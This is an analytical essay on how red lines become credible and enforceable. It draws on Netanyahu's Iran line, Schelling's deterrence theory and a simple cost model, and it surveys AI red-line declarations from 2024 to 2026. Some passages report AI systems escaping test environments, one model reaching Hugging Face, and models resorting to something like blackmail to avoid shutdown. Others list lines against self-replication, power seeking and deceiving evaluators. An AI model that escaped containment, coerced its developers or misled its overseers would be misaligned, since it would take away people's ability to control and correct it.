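# What makes a declared red line for frontier AI credible and enforceable

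## What a red line is and when it constrains anyone

A red line is a publicly declared limit on what someone may do or build, with a stated or implied consequence for crossing it. Governments have long set such limits on territory and weapons. In recent years governments, scientists and companies have also set them on advanced artificial intelligence. Some red lines have changed their targets' behavior, while others failed the first time someone tested them.

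On 27 September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used a diagram of a bomb at the UN General Assembly to set a red line for Iran's nuclear program. He divided the path to a nuclear weapon into three stages: collecting enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched uranium, then enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. He placed the line before the end of the second stage, which he expected Iran to complete by the following spring or summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu’s U.N. Address* (2012).

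Like any red line, that declaration has five elements. The declarer was Netanyahu, speaking for Israel. The addressee, whose conduct he wanted to change, was Iran. The trigger, the event that counts as a crossing, was Iran completing its stock of medium-enriched uranium. The judge, who establishes whether the trigger has occurred, was in effect the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Netanyahu stressed that his figures came from the agency's public reports, not secret intelligence, though Israel would still have decided for itself how to interpret them.

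Netanyahu was vaguest about the consequence. He never said that Israel would bomb anything. He said that the enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations that "we can definitely see and credibly target", and left his listeners to infer the threat. He gave no figure in kilograms either, so analysts supplied one. *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann) put the amount needed for one bomb at 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which Iran would then have to enrich further. *Iran's Nuclear Advance* (Hibbs, 2013) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed such a threshold, and that about 200 kilograms might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges.

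### Self-binding, deterrent and mutual lines

Netanyahu's red line was a deterrent line, in which one actor sets a limit on another's conduct and backs it with a threat. An actor can also declare a self-binding line, which limits its own conduct, as when an AI developer promises to pause. In a mutual line, several actors accept the same limit, each on condition that the others keep to it.

These kinds of red line fail in different ways. The body that declares a self-binding line is also the one it constrains, and often the one that judges compliance. The line can fail without one party defying another, because that body can rewrite it when keeping it becomes burdensome, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026 with its unilateral commitment to pause.

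A red line meant to deter fails when the other side doubts the threat or finds steps too small to be worth punishing. *Salami Tactics* (2021) analyses how an expansionist power uses such steps, repeating limited faits accomplis, which are quick gains that the other side must either accept or escalate to oppose. The method appeals most when retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, each gain is easy to take, the expanding power can calm fears about its next move, and there is more to take. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compares low-level intrusion to a driver who creeps up to a car blocking his way and nudges its fender. He keeps pushing if the other driver yields, and otherwise he has lost only a little paint and can call it an accident.

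Suspicion alone can break a mutual red line. A party that believes its rival is cheating loses its reason to comply, even if the belief is false. Once it stops complying, the rival has a real breach to respond to.

### Credible and enforceable

A red line can be credible without being enforceable, or the reverse. It is credible when the party it addresses believes that whoever declared it would be better off carrying out the consequence than backing down. It is enforceable when someone has the information, authority and means to impose that consequence.

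A promise can be enforceable but only weakly credible. Schelling's example is the American promise to defend France. The United States had missiles that could strike Russia, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would use them to defend France, whereas nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California.

Netanyahu's speech contains the reverse case. He did not draw his line at the detonator, the other main component of a bomb, because Iran could make one in a workshop the size of a classroom. Western and Israeli intelligence services had already failed for over two years to notice an enrichment plant under a mountain. A threat to destroy the detonator workshop would have been easy to believe, given how Israel regarded an Iranian bomb, but Israel could not have carried it out without first finding the workshop.

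### What an AI line can limit

AI red lines involve the same choice of trigger. The four main options are how people use a system, how the system itself behaves, what it is capable of, and what developers do while building it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, uses surveillance to distinguish limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. The European Union's AI Act limits use by restricting how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A limit on behaviour would forbid an AI agent to spy through webcams, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request. Authorities normally enforce limits on use with penalties after a violation, as they do for other human conduct, but they can also enforce limits on behaviour beforehand by imposing design requirements. *AI governance through global red lines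 can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines cannot deter a behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line. It also concedes that developers probably cannot prove this for many current language models.

A line on capability applies to what a system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. If the line is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whoever judges whether a system has crossed it needs an evaluation, meaning a test that brings out the ability. A line on development activity applies even earlier, to steps such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computation or handing AI research over to AI systems.

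For nuclear weapons, use means detonating a bomb, capability means having one that works, and development includes enriching uranium. Netanyahu drew his red line at enrichment because it was the last stage that outsiders could both see and stop. But such a line also covers innocent conduct, since enriched uranium fuels reactors and a very large training run may produce a harmless model.

A red line is also harder to apply to an activity that has already begun. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. A demand not to act is simple and needs no deadline. A demand to stop or reverse something already under way has to specify how far and by when, and the side making the threat usually has to move first. Iran had been enriching uranium for years by 2012, but Netanyahu set the trigger some way beyond the point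 it had reached, which turned a demand to stop into the easier demand to go no further. Anyone who wants to limit something that AI companies already do faces the harder task of compellence.

### A simple model

Suppose the addressee weighs only gains and costs. Crossing the line brings it a gain, G. Punishment would cost it C, but punishment for crossing depends on two things. The judge must detect the crossing and others must accept it as one, which has probability p. The enforcer must then impose the consequence, which has probability q. The expected cost of crossing is therefore pqC. Complying carries a risk as well, because with probability r the enforcer punishes the addressee anyway. Crossing is worth G − pqC and complying is worth −rC, so the addressee stays behind the line when

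(pq − r)C > G.

With a gain of G = 10, the inequality gives these results:

| p | q | r | C | (pq − r)C | The line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 8 | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 12 | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 80 | 16 | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | any | 0 | fails |

Because p and q multiply, a determined enforcer cannot fully make up for a poor judge. If half of all crossings go undetected or end in dispute, the expected penalty for crossing is at most half the full penalty, even if every established crossing is punished. The risk of undeserved punishment, r, weakens deterrence further. With p at 0.5, a one-in-ten chance of it cancels the gain from raising q from 0.4 to 0.6. A heavier penalty can make up the loss only while r is below pq. When the two are equal, no penalty is large enough, and when r is larger, a heavier penalty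 makes crossing more attractive.

The properties recommended for red lines fit into this inequality. Specificity and verifiability raise p. Fixing the consequence in advance should raise q, and so should audience costs, the penalties that leaders suffer from their own public for backing down. In a mutual line, C is what a party loses when its rivals stop holding back, and r is the chance that they stop holding back even if it complies. In a self-binding line, C has to come from staff, customers, investors or regulators who punish a broken promise. If none of them do, C is zero and only the declarer's own convictions restrain it. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real line to one decimal place, so the numbers only illustrate which changes matter and in which direction.

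The enforcer's own calculation determines q. It decides whether to punish after the line has been crossed, and punishing usually brings it large losses. It will punish only if it would lose less that way than by backing down. If it would lose 15 by striking and 5 by retreating, it will retreat. An addressee that can work this out beforehand will put q near zero, however large C is.

Schelling advises whoever declares a red line to get into a position where it cannot help reacting, or where failing to react would be ruinous. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. If the Communists attacked, his troops had to fight, and the United States probably had to help them. When deterrence fails, Schelling writes, it is usually because someone saw an option that the government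 had neglected to close off. Barack Obama had such an option over Syria's chemical weapons. He passed the question of an attack to Congress, which declined to act, as Zakaria recalls in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*.

Larger threats can make this problem worse, since carrying them out often does more harm to the side that made them. Schelling says that tanks facing rioters may lack credibility because they threaten too much, and that a mildly electrified bumper protects the tanks better. In the model's terms, a smaller C can bring a much larger q.

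### Why a threat needs an assurance

The r in the inequality comes from another of Schelling's points. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he also believes that he will be safe if he stops. Without that assurance, he has no reason to stop. Schelling sometimes hinted to one of his children that he was about to get angry, to make the child behave, but the threat stopped working when another child pointed out that Daddy was already mad.

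Deterrent threats have an advantage here, because each day that the addressee stays back and goes unpunished is evidence that compliance prevents punishment. A compellent demand comes with no such record, so someone who has just moved back a mile cannot be sure that they won't be told to move another.

Even strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. Pauly argues that coercion often fails because targets expect to be punished even if they comply. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more severe and more believable also undermine the promise not to punish a target that complies. For example, a military build-up near the addressee's border raises both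 q and r. When p is 0.5, a build-up that adds 0.2 to q does harm if it adds more than 0.1 to r.

Netanyahu gave Iran only a weak assurance. He said an Iranian retreat would give sanctions and diplomacy more time to make Iran dismantle its nuclear weapons programme altogether, and he likened a nuclear-armed Iran to a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda. An Iranian official could reasonably have concluded that staying behind the line would only postpone an attack.

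### What the model leaves out

The inequality leaves out norms. Many people keep to a limit because they think crossing it would be wrong, without ever calculating G. This is one reason the World Economic Forum article proposes that red lines cover conduct that is already obviously unacceptable.

It also obscures misperception. The addressee responds to his own estimates of p, q and r, which may be far from the true values. Schelling adds that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

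Finally, the model treats a state or a company as a single decision-maker. In a company, the team that gains from a launch is often not the one that would suffer the consequences of a breach. Internal divisions can also make a red line more credible. Many US senators resented President Kennedy's restraint over Cuba in 1962, and Schelling thinks their anger may have helped persuade Moscow and Havana that there were political limits to his patience.

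### Tested and untested lines

When nobody crosses a red line, it is hard to tell whether the line stopped them or they never wanted to cross it. Netanyahu credited NATO's founding treaty with helping to keep the peace in Europe for nearly half a century. Perhaps it did, but the record would look the same if the Soviet Union had never meant to attack. Likewise, a developer that promises not to release a model with a certain ability will keep that promise without effort as long as no model has that ability.

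Looking only at crises creates the opposite bias. Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that challengers choose their crises. Those who challenge a defender they expect to fight back tend to be the ones who want the prize most. Threats the defender issues after the challenge will therefore tend to fail in exactly the cases where they are most credible, and a historian who counted only crises might conclude that credibility is useless. According to Fearon, this problem can arise wherever a historical "case" results from choices by people who also influence its outcome.

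The informative cases, then, are red lines that someone had both a motive and the means to cross. A fair comparison needs lines that collapsed as well as lines that held, and arms control, war, public finance, embryo research and the AI industry provide examples of both. These examples are better evidence of how lines fail than of how often they fail. It also helps to allow for results in between, as Danilovic (2001) did by counting compromise as a midpoint between success and failure in a data set of deterrence attempts from 1895 to 1985.

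The Iranian line belongs near that midpoint. By May 2013 Iran had produced 324 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, well over the estimated amount needed for a bomb. But it had kept only 182 kilograms as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further, and had sent the rest for conversion into solid oxide. By November total production had reached 410 kilograms and the gas stock was 196 kilograms, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran had the means to cross the line, and it took deliberate steps that kept it below.

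Iran's reasons are less clear. It said that it needed the oxide for reactor fuel, but Hibbs calculated that it was converting far more than its research reactor could use. Some Western officials attributed the conversion to fear of attack. Hibbs wrote in May 2013 that no one really knew why Iran was doing it, but by November, according to Ynetnews, he was telling reporters that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli strike. The timing also makes it harder to credit the speech, since the slowdown began in the second half of 2012 and may have started before the speech was given.

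The restraint was also narrow, and the red line most likely limited little beyond the one quantity it covered. Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas within weeks, although Davenport and colleagues thought that it might lose up to 60 percent of the material and would struggle to hide the work from inspectors. Meanwhile, Iran raised the number of advanced centrifuges installed at Natanz from 180 to 689 in about three months. These were not yet enriching uranium, but once running they would let Iran finish enriching uranium for a bomb sooner.

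In June 2025, almost thirteen years after the speech, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The bombing began on the day the IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities, and the agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's latest estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes. The strikes imposed a very large C, but they also left the judge unable to tell whether Iran crosses any new line.

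## Red lines declared for AI so far

Calls for limits on AI began well before today's models. In 2018, hundreds of experts backed the Universal Guidelines for AI, which include a duty to shut down any AI system that people can no longer meaningfully control. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, which requires parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition to governments, counts all three as existing red lines. A newer group of declarations, starting in March 2024, focuses on the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them.

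### Scientists and companies in 2024

The most detailed list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they published the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five lines:

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems that are as capable or more so.
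- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

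The red line on deception protects the testing that the other lines depend on, because an AI system that can fool its testers can cross any of those lines without anyone finding out.

The scientists also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's regulations against a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. This would penalize a country's whole AI industry for weak regulation, rather than an individual developer for crossing a line. The scientists gave no figures for the thresholds and had no power to carry out these proposals.

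Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, leading AI companies each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. A company that could not bring the risks below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company sets these red lines for itself and judges whether a model has reached them. The thresholds are in the companies' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

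### The Global Call and the dispute over its wording

The Global Call, published in September 2025 during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. Three research and advocacy groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, organised it with 20 partner organisations. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

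The organisers chose that date partly because of forecasts. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts thought AI systems might be able to spread across the internet by themselves as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. A limit agreed after that might require companies to give up systems they had already built.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains no red lines. Critics objected that a demand for clear and verifiable lines should include some, and the organisers replied that they needed a general text to build a coalition. On the campaign's website, they explain that it does not focus on endorsing specific lines, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. They give ten examples of what a line might cover. Six concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and four concern AI systems themselves,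 such as models that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

The critics have a good point, because a government can support red lines in general without agreeing to give anything up. Readers also can't tell from a signature which limits the signatory would accept. The Beijing scientists had named five lines eighteen months earlier, although a meeting of scientists can agree on wording more easily than 300 public figures can.

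Precise wording, however, does divide people. The Beijing scientists would forbid AI systems that can improve themselves without human approval *and assistance*, while the Global Call's organisers give the example of forbidding systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. If an AI company authorised its models to build their own successor without human help, the Beijing wording, read literally, would forbid it and the organisers' wording would allow it. An employee of an AI company might well sign the looser version and refuse the stricter one. The organisations that signed the Global Call include both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds AI models, and the two would probably not have agreed on either wording.

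In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, and they have been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

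The agreement so far is only about which subjects the red lines should cover. A developer could not tell from "offensive cyber capabilities" whether it may release its next model. The general text attracted a broad coalition, but the harder negotiation is still to come, and nobody can say whether a more specific text would have got further.

### Appeals at the UN in September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Speaking in Geneva, he asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what they will never permit AI to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Including supply-chain countries is useful because those that make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, can withhold something every developer needs.

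Türk came close to naming a trigger. He described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Both have precedents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than one lab has published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail. If governments adopted Türk's examples as triggers, they would have to decide what to do about companies whose models had already met them.

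Two weeks later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though the text remains open for other leaders to endorse.

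The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
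3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

In the text, the leaders use "mandatory" only for tests within protocols that the companies themselves would develop, and they ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. AFP's report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), overstates this by saying that they urged binding safety measures.

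Still, the third request calls for states to meet when a system reaches a threshold, and few of these declarations specify any response to a crossed line. The leaders did not specify the thresholds or what the meeting could decide. A meeting is a mild consequence, but it is easy to arrange, so a developer could reasonably expect it to happen.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination at the UN that week. But he wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. Civil-society groups also issued a narrower statement that month, on recursive self-improvement.

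The Global Call's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as a precedent for a coalition without the United States and China. Middle powers and campaigners brought that treaty about even though the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is limited because a country that gives up landmines changes what its own army does, whereas the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese. The signatories can still control access to their markets, which the Beijing scientists also wanted to use as leverage. Companies that want to sell in Germany, Canada or Australia have to follow the law there, but market access gives those countries less influence over a model that a company only uses internally.

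### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the results. The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

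The White House announced the same two steps in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). But it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use that name, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout and mentioned no agreement on the name.

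Neither step is a red line, since neither country accepted any limits. It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger use of the channel, or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an "incident" when it announced the result, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

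Some observers still saw value in the arrangements. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

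Trump and Xi came closer to declaring a red line when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, the principle now extends to other military decisions.

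The agreement's scope depends on which of his statements one uses. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he described the agreement as covering the launch of a major military operation. The first version would apply to a drone that picks its own target, but the last might not if a person had ordered the operation.

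Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Open questions include what makes an action "major", whether a human who approves a hundred targets a minute counts as involved, how either government would check the other's compliance, and what it would do about a breach.

The US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

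Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which they had discussed for 13 years. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted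 binding rules.

Three days later, UN secretary-general António Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The American position in Geneva makes the Shenzhen understanding harder to rely on. Bessent says the United States accepts that humans must take part in major military decisions, yet it argued against turning a related principle into law.

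### The end-of-2026 goal

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call's signatories had asked for, and they were almost certain to miss the deadline. G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, and Trump and Xi planned to meet there too. But the United States, the host, had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had also outlined a more modest result for 2026. Either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing countries would issue a joint statement launching treaty negotiations. The Finnish-Norwegian call resembles the joint statement, but its signatories launched no negotiations. On 24 November, Guterres still said that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods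 to evaluate and verify risks.

The red line on autonomous weapons has made the clearest progress this year of the organisers' ten examples, but even there the experts' deadline is late 2028, almost two years after the Global Call's deadline.

### The missing elements

The table sets out the five elements for each declaration.

| Declaration | Declarer | Addressee | Trigger | Judge | Consequence |
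|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Scientists | Governments and developers | Five abilities or behaviours, without measurements | Regulators and international auditors (proposed) | Loss of market access (proposed) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI companies | The same companies | Thresholds that each company sets | The company itself | The company does not develop or deploy the model |
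| Global Call, September 2025 | Public figures and organisations | Governments | None, but ten examples | International verification body (proposed) | Penalties under national law (proposed) |
| Türk's appeal, 7 September 2026 | UN human rights chief | Countries that host or supply AI development | Two examples of AI that is "too powerful" | Left for countries to agree | Left for countries to agree |
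| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders | Companies, governments and UN members | Capability thresholds, not specified | Independent evaluators and a possible new institution | States meet |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | US and China | Each other | None, as neither accepted a limit | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Each other | Major military action without a human involved | Not explained | Not explained |
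| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Governments at a UN conference | States | For experts to draft | Undecided | Undecided |

Declared red lines most often lack a judge and a consequence, and where these do appear, they are mostly proposals. Only the Seoul commitments assign an existing judge, which is the company whose model is in question. The Global Call's organisers want a body modelled on the IAEA, but no international body inspects AI developers yet. Triggers are more common, but most are subjects or examples that nobody could measure a model against.

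The more complete red lines tend to come from people with little power to enforce them. The Beijing scientists proposed five lines, an audit and a penalty, but could not impose any of them. The American and Chinese presidents could enforce a limit on nearly all the leading developers, but the one they reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen covers only their armed forces.

One likely reason is that a government gives up little by endorsing a principle unless someone else can rule that it has broken the principle and act on that ruling. Kratsios's objection to global governance would apply to almost any international body with that authority.

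## Specificity: whether everyone can tell where the line is

The Shenzhen understanding applies only to "major" actions, but nobody has defined the word. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat without a human order, Washington could say that the action wasn't major and Beijing could disagree, without either of them lying.

A red line is specific to the extent that observers who want opposite verdicts, given the same facts about an act, still agree on whether it crosses the line. The test uses opposed observers because friends can agree on almost any wording. In the inequality (pq − r)C > G, p was the chance that the judge detects a crossing and that others accept it as one. Specificity determines how likely others are to accept it, so good surveillance is of little use if both sides can see the same evidence and still disagree about whether it shows a crossing.

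Specificity differs from strictness, which is how much a line forbids. People who ask for "stronger" red lines often want one of these and get the other. A ban on all "harmful" AI would be very strict but hardly specific. A ban on training any model with more than 10^40 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be completely specific but too lax to constrain any developer.

### Gaps that invite an advance

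The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how rivals exploit unclear lines. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) gives the example of a criminal with a gun who can shoot a rich man and take his wallet, demand the wallet under threat, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back. The third option is a fait accompli. The criminal doesn't need a believable threat to take the wallet this way, although one helps him keep it. The method only works when the gain is small enough for the victim to let it go.

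States take territory this way far more often than by threats. From 1918 to 2016 they made 112 such land grabs but won only 13 cessions of territory through publicly declared threats, according to Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017). The 13 exclude private threats, so coercion probably worked somewhat more often, but private threats would have to be very common to close a gap of almost nine to one.

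Altman (2015) found in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' core territories or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. He argues that grey areas make land grabs more likely because they make it easier to gain something without starting a war. Of 36 island seizures since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim.

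Altman's theory identifies four weaknesses in a red line:

- It can be arbitrary, with nothing to mark it off from the points on either side.
- It can be imprecise, so that some acts are neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden.
- It can be incomplete, leaving another route to the same gain.
- It can be unverifiable, so that nobody can establish whether someone has crossed it.

Schelling argued that arbitrary lines are hard to hold, in a passage on limited nuclear war reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. If a side may use ten nuclear weapons, there is no clear reason it may not use eleven, or twenty. If it may destroy one special bridge, it will soon find a second target that is almost as compelling. A rule against any nuclear weapons is easier to hold because there is no similar line nearby to move to. Rivers and national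 boundaries have the same quality, and the Yalu, which is both, is "doubly distinctive".

In Berlin in 1948, each side found a way around the other's line. Western troops in the city made an armed attack very dangerous for the Soviet Union, so it closed the roads, railways and canals instead. The Western powers had a written agreement with Moscow on air corridors but none on land routes. They flew in food and coal, and Soviet commanders had to choose between shooting down transport aircraft and letting them through. Altman, who tested his theory on this crisis and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, describes both as contests to advance without attacking.

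He and Nicholas Miller applied the four weaknesses to nuclear proliferation in 2017. A government that wants to keep another from getting the bomb can draw its line at a weapons programme, enrichment, a finished weapon or a test explosion. "No weapons programme" is imprecise. Christopher Way and Philipp Bleek each catalogued past programmes, with hindsight and no stake in the answer, and still disagree on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued nuclear weapons or only explored the idea. "No tests" is much more precise, but incomplete, because a country can build bombs without testing them. South Africa did so, and Pakistan waited until 1998 to test.

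Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 an American official, Paul Warnke, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. Warnke thought having a weapon was enough to introduce it.

Better wording has limits. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 and traces many to concern for image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). People with those motives may not study the wording closely. Repeated slicing is also rarer than the phrase "salami tactics" suggests, since Altman and Miller list only seven cases over territory since 1918. Altman warns that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea" and often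 prefers a tripwire, meaning troops stationed where an intruder would have to fight them.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo research has an unusually specific line. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock how to regulate the new science. Its 1984 report recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, and Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Scientists must stop 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks the body's future axis. Until about that stage, an embryo can still split into twins.

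Warnock admitted that the number was arbitrary, but she wanted a clear limit. "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). People who disagree about whether an embryo is a person can read the same laboratory log and agree on whether the scientist broke the law. The primitive streak also makes the number less arbitrary, since it ties day 14 to a change in the embryo.

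For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not constrain scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in culture for that long. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for about 13 days and then stopped. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than technical limits, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine. The years since 2016 are therefore much better evidence of the rule's strength than the decades before, because scientists have had both the means and a motive to go further. The third and fourth weeks of development are largely unknown, and studying them might help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders.

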